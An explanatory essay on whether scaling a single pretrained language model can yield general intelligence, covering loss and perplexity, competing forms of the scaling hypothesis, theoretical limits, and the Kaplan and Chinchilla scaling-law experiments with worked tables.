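# Does general intelligence emerge from scaling one base model, and how could one tell that scaling has stopped paying?

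## What is being scaled, and what would count as stopping

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, computer code and other material one small piece at a time. Since the late 2010s, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means giving the networks more adjustable numbers (parameters) and training them on more text with more computation. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as training GPT-3.

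Some researchers expect a network of this kind, made large enough, to become generally intelligent. Others expect it to level off short of that, and think general intelligence will need a different design or a different way of learning. A developer who keeps scaling past the point where it pays wastes a great deal of money, and one who stops early may abandon a method that was still working. The dispute is muddled because people who announce that scaling has stopped often mean different events.

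### How developers make a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training starts from a network with random parameters. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it, the network takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula scores how much probability went to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation then adjusts the parameters to make the true text a little more probable. Pretraining repeats this process over a very large body of text, code and other data, and produces the base model.

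A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions occur in its data. In 2020, a large base model, GPT-3, surprised people by doing arithmetic, translating and unscrambling anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as a sign that the network had learned to pick up new tasks through size alone.

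Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-answered questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as a second stage of training, separate from pretraining, that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

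Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise the training has nothing to reward. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Patel (2023) presents a dialogue between a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The believer explains that if a model completes a long proof once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that one attempt, and the success rate may rise to ten in a hundred and then ninety, after which harder tasks come within reach.

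Developers can also use more computation after training, when the model is answering a question. This is called inference compute. The model may write out long reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with both training compute and inference compute. "Scaling" can therefore refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and progress may continue in one while another stalls. The claim that general intelligence emerges from scaling one base model is about pretraining.

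### Loss and perplexity

Developers judge a base model by how well it predicts text that they kept out of its training. Suppose the text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, the three surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 here. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted the same text better would have a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

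| Model | First token | Second token | Third token | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 2.00 bits | 4.00 |
| B | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1.33 bits | 2.52 |

For a text of T tokens, the loss is −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎), where p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) is the probability the model assigned to token t given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, model A's loss becomes 1.39, and its perplexity, now calculated as e^1.39, is still 4. The bits also measure storage. An encoding program would need about 6 bits to store the three tokens using model A's predictions and about 4 using model B's. This is why some researchers call a base model a compressor.

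Real differences between generations look small on this scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main evaluation text. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.5, though users found the two models very different.

Loss is an imperfect measure. Developers use different evaluation texts and, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, split text into tokens differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Loss also cannot reach zero, because no one could predict real text perfectly. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A trivial flaw can also badly distort an average. In *Analysis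 of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the evaluation text makes its perplexity infinite.

### Three strengths of the scaling hypothesis

The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that one base model, scaled far enough, becomes generally intelligent. In Gwern's version, once researchers have an architecture they can apply uniformly and enlarge, they need only train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. Few people hold this view in its pure form. Gwern thought GPT-3 was a big part of what was needed, but not all of it, and expected developers to add reinforcement learning on top of large networks.

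The middle form, which Pachocki holds, is that scale supplies the ability and post-training draws it out. A developer builds a large computer, pretrains a compressor on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to "elicit the latent capabilities of that model". He gives the example of reasoning. GPT-4 could already make productive use of written-out intermediate steps, and OpenAI then deliberately trained for that ability. Larsen and his co-authors go further than Pachocki. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, there would still be a route to general intelligence even if pretraining stopped improving.

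The weak form holds that scale is necessary but not sufficient. In 2020 Gwern used the name "weak scaling hypothesis" for a view he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as one might copy a brain module by module, though each piece will be large and will improve with scale. The weak and middle forms are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction depends largely on whether reinforcement learning reveals what the base model could already do or adds something that was missing. Patel's sceptic held in 2023 that nobody had shown it adding anything.

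The rival claim is that general intelligence needs another architecture or another method of learning. The sceptic in Patel's dialogue argues that a model that has taken in the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input and still reasons poorly is probably not generalising, and that more of the same input will not fix this. Ord makes a milder claim. He thinks the inefficiency of current scaling suggests that better approaches exist, since the human mind learns without an internet's worth of text. But today's architecture could still reach general intelligence at enormous expense even if Ord is right. Only the stricter claim, that current designs level off below general intelligence at any affordable scale, contradicts the strong and middle forms.

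All of these positions depend on the term "intelligence", which has no agreed definition. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 expert definitions, and Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* reports that no two quite agreed. Arguments about scaling mostly rely on two ideas of intelligence. One is breadth, the range of tasks that a system can perform. OpenAI's charter uses this idea when it defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The other is learning efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a system needs to master a new task. A system trained on a vast record of every existing occupation would have breadth but might be very inefficient at learning anything new, while a bright child can do far fewer tasks but needs little practice to learn another. Base models don't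 fit neatly into either category, since pretraining uses far more text than any person reads, yet the finished model can pick up some tasks from a handful of examples. A model family could therefore stop improving on one of these measures and keep improving on the other.

### Four meanings of "scaling has stopped"

Diminishing returns, a common complaint about scaling, have been part of scaling laws from the beginning. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute, and the early ones were power laws with very small exponents. Ord calculates from OpenAI's 2020 curves that loss varied with compute to the power of about −0.05, so halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took roughly a million times the compute. Gwern argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that because returns always diminish, the term "diminishing returns" is informative only if it means results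 worse than the known power laws predict.

Ord separates three things that the debate tends to treat as one: the scaling laws, the yearly growth in the compute that developers put into pretraining, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in that compute. About three years after GPT-4, he thought the scaling laws might well be holding with no break in the trend, while compute growth and the value of each increase had both declined. Whether lower loss still brings useful ability can be treated as a fourth question, and each of the four calls for different evidence.

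**Loss falls less than its scaling law predicts.** This is Gwern's test, and the only one of the four claims that would mean the law had failed. To check it, researchers train models of different sizes with one recipe, fit a curve to the smaller ones, and compare a larger model's loss with the curve's prediction. Patel recounts that OpenAI reported doing this for GPT-4, with predictions from runs that used up to ten thousand times less compute. A chart of loss by release date is not enough, because it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better data or algorithms. This limits what can be concluded from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss can also flatten near a floor without breaking the law, if the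 formula includes a constant for irreducible loss.

**The law holds, but each gain is worth less than it costs.** Ord notes that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures do, so a small and very expensive fall in loss could still pay if it let a system take over a large amount of human work. Whether scaling pays also depends on the alternatives. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pretraining lost ground in 2025 partly because researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. A developer who moves money to reinforcement learning for that reason has learned that it is currently better value than more pretraining, which can change as relative prices change.

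**Developers stopped increasing compute.** The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A limited supply of chips was part of the reason. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs at the start of 2025. A run continuing the old trend, at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP), would have tied up at least 200,000 of them, he said, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Anthropic also held back. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is under five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

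A pause like this can look like a failure of the method. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Anyone who took the flat stretch as proof that pretraining was exhausted would have been proved wrong within months.

**Loss falls but useful ability does not improve.** A blog post from the GPT-3 period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted roughly this: later models would be better at producing text that sounds like reasoning without being smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which had the heavy reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, lower loss went with a higher score. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many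 benchmarks. By the figures that IT之家 takes from Kaplan, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. o3 did have that heavier training, so its higher score despite higher loss is weak evidence for the prediction.

Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) studied downloadable reasoning models and estimated that, at a fixed base-model perplexity, their capability scores rose 52% as fast as the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, base models could stop improving for years while the products built on them kept improving at about half the earlier rate, and benchmark scores alone would not reveal the plateau.

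## Theoretical arguments that scale is enough, and that it is not

Loss curves and benchmark scores describe models that already exist. Predicting what a model a thousand times larger would do, or claiming that no such model could be generally intelligent, requires theory as well as data. Most of the theoretical arguments are short and depend on one or two premises that are easy to miss.

### The bitter lesson

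The best-known argument for scale, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to program in human knowledge of the subject, which helped for a while. Then computing became cheaper, and a more general method that could use the extra computation overtook theirs. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep neural networks, which use even less human knowledge and more computation, later did better still.

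Richard Sutton, who helped invent reinforcement learning, concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the machine. His premises are that computation keeps getting cheaper, and that gains from hand-built knowledge level off while search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Four successes make this a sensible bet but don't prove it. "Learning" also covers many methods besides predicting text, and the essay doesn't discuss large language models. Even the winning vision systems kept some built-in structure, because they use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. So the lesson supports methods that can use more computation, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction is the right method or how much computation would be enough.

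### Does predicting text require understanding it?

Another argument for scale is that predicting text well enough amounts to understanding. What people write depends on facts, logic, cause and effect, and what other people are thinking. On this view, a model that keeps getting better at predicting text eventually runs out of shallow patterns to learn, and can then improve only by modelling the things the text depends on.

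*The Scaling Hypothesis* traces how this might happen, measuring loss in bits per character. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter occurs cuts this to about 5, and knowing which words exist cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, what remains is harder to learn, and learning it reduces the loss by less. A model that has to guess whether Janelle is "he" or "she" loses about 1 bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character over a sentence. Forgetting whether someone in a story is alive or dead adds far less than that on average, because it matters so rarely. People manage about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern places most of what we call reasoning in the last few tenths of a bit between models and people. Memorising cannot close that gap. A network can store thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition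 takes up, but it cannot store every sum on the internet, so with enough data the procedure becomes the more compact solution.

The argument is strongest for perfect prediction, which no model achieves. The evidence is mixed for prediction that is good but imperfect. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two experiments. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, though it had not been given the board or the rules. In a later study, a model learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost without error, but its internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Evidently, very good prediction on familiar material does not guarantee a correct model of what underlies that material.

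Gwern had his own doubts about whether pretraining would work in practice, until GPT-3 changed his mind. Computer scientists know of algorithms that would solve any problem on a computer larger than the universe, and he thought pretraining might be another method that works only in principle. It might have needed more text than exists, or an architecture that nobody had invented.

*larger language models may disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, sets out what the argument needs:

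1. More compute and data will go on lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the true randomness of text.
3. A model that had captured every pattern in the text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Affordable increases in scale make models noticeably more capable.

Nostalgebraist accepted everything except the claim about affordable increases, arguing that the abilities that matter might arrive after one more tenfold increase in scale or after a hundred. They might also depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Nostalgebraist was unconvinced by the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which believers in scaling cited as evidence, because on most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well from examples in its prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, had done after fine-tuning.

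That comparison has proved a poor forecast. Patel pointed out in *Richard Sutton* that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But those models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their success supports the claim about affordable increases for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, and is weaker evidence for pretraining alone.

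### Why loss follows a power law

A theory of how loss falls might show how quickly abilities should arrive. One such theory treats the data as points on a curved surface, or manifold, inside a space with many more dimensions. The surface's dimension, d, is the number of independent ways in which the examples vary. *Explaining neural scaling laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a regime in which a network does well near its training examples and worse in the gaps between them. With D examples, the typical gap shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), and the error shrinks as a power of the gap. Halving the gap takes 4 times the data when d is 2, about 1,000 times when d is 10, and about a million times when d is 20. Slow improvement should therefore be expected when the data vary in many independent ways, and it does not show that a network has run out of capacity.

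Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills, that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first, and that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, as word frequencies do. Suppose the skill ranked k comes up in proportion to 1/k², that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, and that each saves the same amount of loss whenever it comes up. Then:

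| Skills learned | How often the rarest of them comes up, compared with the commonest | Data needed, compared with learning one skill | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | 100 times | 6% |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 10,000 times | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 times | 0.06% |

The total loss falls smoothly even though the network gains each skill separately. Michaud and his co-authors confirmed the pattern on artificial tasks and found tentative signs of it in language models.

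If models learn skills in order of how often the training text uses them, they learn rare skills late, and learning one barely lowers the average loss. An ability used in only a handful of specialist papers might matter more to science than a thousand common ones, but a developer watching the average loss could not tell whether the model had it. A model would not learn a skill that its training text never requires, at any scale. Developers can change the order by adding text or practice tasks that use the skill they want. Because a skill's frequency depends on the training data, slow learning of rare skills does not by itself mean that a different architecture is needed.

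Neither theory predicts where improvement ends. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, goes further by deriving separate exponents for data and model size from the way tokens in a text depend on one another. But he assumes that these dependencies themselves follow power laws, which partly determines the shape of the curve. In his formula, loss depends on whichever of data and model size is scarcer, so a developer who runs out of useful text would soon gain almost nothing by enlarging the network.

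### Compounding errors and ceilings on reliability

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued in talks since 2023 that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. His argument assumes that each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never correct them. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length.

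| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if every premise is true, the table does not show a fixed limit on length, because each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model write about ten times as much at the same reliability. The achievable length grows as long as scale keeps reducing errors.

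The premise that errors are permanent is also false for much of what models do. Patel notes that a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance per token of going off course and, once off course, a 1% chance per token of noticing and recovering. As the output grows longer, its chance of being on course levels off at about 91%, or 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001). Without recovery, its chance of still being on course after 10,000 tokens would be 0.005%. Reliability over long outputs therefore depends on how well the model detects its own mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

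Majumdar makes the argument more carefully. His proof of exponential decay also assumes that later tokens never undo an error, but he then adds a checker that inspects the output and repairs it, which slows the decay. Checking works best where mistakes can be detected locally. A program can flag a missing bracket in code immediately, but nobody can fully judge a poem's opening line before reading the rest. His analysis therefore predicts that long outputs will be more reliable in programming than in poetry.

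He also derives a ceiling on reliability that does not depend on length. The ceiling, R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and I(X;Y) is the part that the input X resolves. If four answers are equally likely and the prompt rules out two of them, the prompt supplies 1 of the 2 bits needed, so the ceiling is one half. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, the ceiling is 1, so perfect reliability is possible in principle. For a medical diagnosis it may be lower, but more tests can raise it. For creative writing, more input cannot raise it all the way to 1, because readers disagree about what is good.

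As support, Majumdar observes that the best scores have converged near the maximum on mathematics benchmarks but well below it on most writing benchmarks. The same pattern could appear if current models shared a weakness in writing that a later generation will overcome. The theorem is sound, but it gives no reason to replace language models with something else, because it applies to every architecture and a human writer who saw only the prompt would face the same ceiling.

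### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. The model passes information through those layers once to produce each token, so a long problem gets no more layers than a short one. For example, if five people keep swapping seats and the model has to give the final seating immediately, it has the same number of layers to work with however many swaps there are.

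In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this limit exact by showing that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can, in one pass, solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that the general seat-swapping problem lies outside this class, though no one has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve every length of the problem in one pass, however wide its layers are or however much text it was trained on.

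Writing out the steps removes the restriction. Every token the model writes adds another pass through the layers, so it can write down the new seating after each swap and read it back before dealing with the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), by the same two researchers, shows that if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the size of the problem, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

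Both results concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, and do not show that training will find that setting. Still, they rule out a base model that answers every hard question instantly, but leave open whether the same model could answer them if given time to reason.

### The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue for a far stronger result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method. She only has to find a program, within some maximum length, that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that if she had an efficient general method for this, she could also solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient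 solution. They conclude that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence in practice, because the resources required would grow impossibly fast as situations became more complex.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to the proof's assumption that the learning method must cope with arbitrary patterns of situations and behaviour, including ones constructed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn. Learning systems are also biased towards some solutions, and these biases may suit the data they are given. For example, learning an arbitrary rule for sorting pictures would be hopeless, but networks learn to recognise cats because real pictures have structure.

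To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it is among the hard cases, which nobody has done. A successful proof would also count against any machine that learned from data, including most proposed replacements for language models.

### Skill, learning and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, questioned whether high scores show intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough rules or training data, as chess programs show. A language model's rising scores may therefore reflect more training data rather than greater intelligence.

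A good reply is that pretraining may itself make a model quicker to learn. GPT-3 gained more from examples in its prompt than smaller models did. But *larger language models may disappoint you* describes experiments by janus, another pseudonymous researcher, which suggested that a clear enough instruction could work as well as many examples. In those cases, the examples had indicated which of the model's existing skills to use, and the model had learned nothing new. Chollet's distinction leaves open the possibility that scale produces efficient learning, but it requires evidence from tasks the training data could not have covered. He designed his ARC puzzles with this in mind.

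Comparisons with people are also harder to interpret than they look. Transformer compares a teenager's 50 supervised hours of driving practice with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving system. But the teenager began with years of experience of moving around and a brain that evolution had shaped for the physical world. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general.

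Sutton's more recent criticism is that language models do not keep learning after training. In the interview with Patel, he said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world and gets no feedback from the world on whether its answer was right. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with his former student and co-founder, he added the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent learns in advance is an approximation that will fail somewhere, and the agent must keep learning from its own experience. Because a language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, Sutton concludes that it lacks something essential to intelligence, however large it is.

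As a result, he now considers language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use huge amounts of computation, but they depend on human writing, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Patel replied that such a system could start from a language model and add reinforcement learning. He cited the Olympiad results as evidence that models can acquire goals. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his related claim that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. Developers have already supplied that evaluation from outside where a program can check the answer,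 as with code or formal proofs. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, where no such checker exists.

The disagreement is also narrower than Sutton's language suggests. Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that he had no objection to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model could keep learning afterwards. As a partial example, he cited Cursor, a maker of programming software, which updates its code-completion model using data pooled from many users. Learning from one person's experience is harder, because adjusting the whole network to a single new example tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed hope to prevent this by giving every parameter its own learned rate of change and by regularly adding new random units to the network. Javed expects that a language model would have to be trained from scratch with these methods.

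They have not yet shown that this works at the scale of today's models. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton acknowledged in July 2026 that he could not immediately build the full design he calls OaK, and said general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. His argument is a reason to expect a frozen model to struggle with work that keeps changing. Only trials can show how far long prompts, stored notes and periodic retraining can make up for frozen parameters.

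### Why theory gives no stopping point

Two of these arguments imply definite limits. If the complexity conjecture is true, a transformer cannot solve arbitrarily long sequential problems in a single pass, and no model can reliably supply information that its input leaves undetermined. Neither limit rules out general intelligence, since people also need paper for long calculations and ask questions when they lack facts. The intractability theorem would rule out much more, but it depends on a premise about human behaviour that its supporters have not established.

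The other arguments mainly affect who has to produce evidence. Given the bitter lesson, someone proposing a hand-designed alternative should show that it keeps improving with more computation. Chollet's distinction means that anyone who offers a high score as proof of general intelligence should provide further evidence, and Sutton's criticism means the same for anyone who expects a frozen model to master a changing job.

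None of these arguments yields a number of parameters or FLOP at which gains would end. Complexity results describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, but usually leave out the constants needed to tell whether a particular problem can be solved with the compute available. Theories of power laws rely on assumed or measured values for key quantities, such as the dimension of the data or the frequency of skills, and a power law has no natural end point. Predicting a model's loss also differs from predicting its abilities. Gwern wrote in 2020 that he did not know what new abilities another 30% fall in loss would bring after GPT-3, and that as far as he knew nobody else did either.

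## Training experiments that vary size, data and architecture

Theory doesn't determine the constants in scaling laws, so researchers estimate them by training series of small models and fitting the laws to the losses. These experiments provide the most controlled evidence about scaling, because researchers can change one thing at a time. But nearly all of the evidence is about loss, and most of it comes from models far smaller than the ones people argue about.

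### How large a model should be for its data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

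Kaplan's team also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for the same compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The team found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. Developers did roughly this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

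In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways, by tracing the lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute, by comparing model sizes at nine fixed levels of compute, and by fitting a formula to all the results. By these estimates, the best size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so as compute increases, model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

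Hoffmann's team then tested the prediction. At 10²¹ FLOP, they trained a 4.74-billion-parameter model, the size given by Kaplan's rule, and a 2.80-billion-parameter model on more text. The smaller model reached a lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a varied test collection and scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. A developer who kept enlarging models without adding text would have seen the returns shrink, and might have concluded that scaling had stopped working when the real problem was how the compute was divided between model size and text.

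Hoffmann's team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules of their own. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, and Hoffmann's team found that the trend bent slightly as models grew.

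*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) explains the disagreement by changing Kaplan's set-up one step at a time. A copy of the original set-up gave an exponent near 0.88 (Kaplan's figure of 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text per training step). Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Correcting the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, lowered it to 0.52. The last figure came from runs without learning-rate decay, so the learning-rate schedule may not have caused the disagreement after all. Kaplan's points lay close to a straight line throughout, but a line can fit well and still have the wrong slope if some choice in the set-up affects small models more than large ones.

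### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann's third method used a formula that has since become standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the randomness of text. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

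In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit. They lacked the original data, so they recovered 240 points from a published chart by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. Their constants were E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to two larger models. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies both size and data by √10, or about 3.2. The three numbers in each sum are the floor, the size penalty and the data penalty.

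| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 | 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86 | 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.92 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81 | 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.89 |

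These losses use natural logarithms and DeepMind's own text, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's.

With the published constants, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, the part above the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12. The replication's estimate of the floor is higher by about 0.13, which is as much as that hundredfold increase gains. Reaching a loss of 1.80 would take about 220 times Chinchilla's compute under the published constants, but no amount of compute would be enough under the replication's. The replication's floor has a standard error of 0.03, so 1.80 is within its margin of error, and the data do not settle whether that loss is unreachable or would just take much more compute.

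The replication is the better fit. At the best division of a compute budget, shifting a little compute between size and data doesn't change the predicted loss. With this formula, that happens when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 with the published constants, which implies that the model was trained on far too little text, although Hoffmann's other two methods had pointed to about that size. With the replication's constants, the two products are almost equal.

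Besiroglu's team traced the problem to two mistakes. Hoffmann's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the formula raises a trillion to that power. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. Stopping early produced error margins so narrow that, by Besiroglu's estimate, they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

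### Curves that fit equally well

Even a correct fitting program returns only one curve, though many others may match the data as closely. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the same formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. The highest and lowest resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

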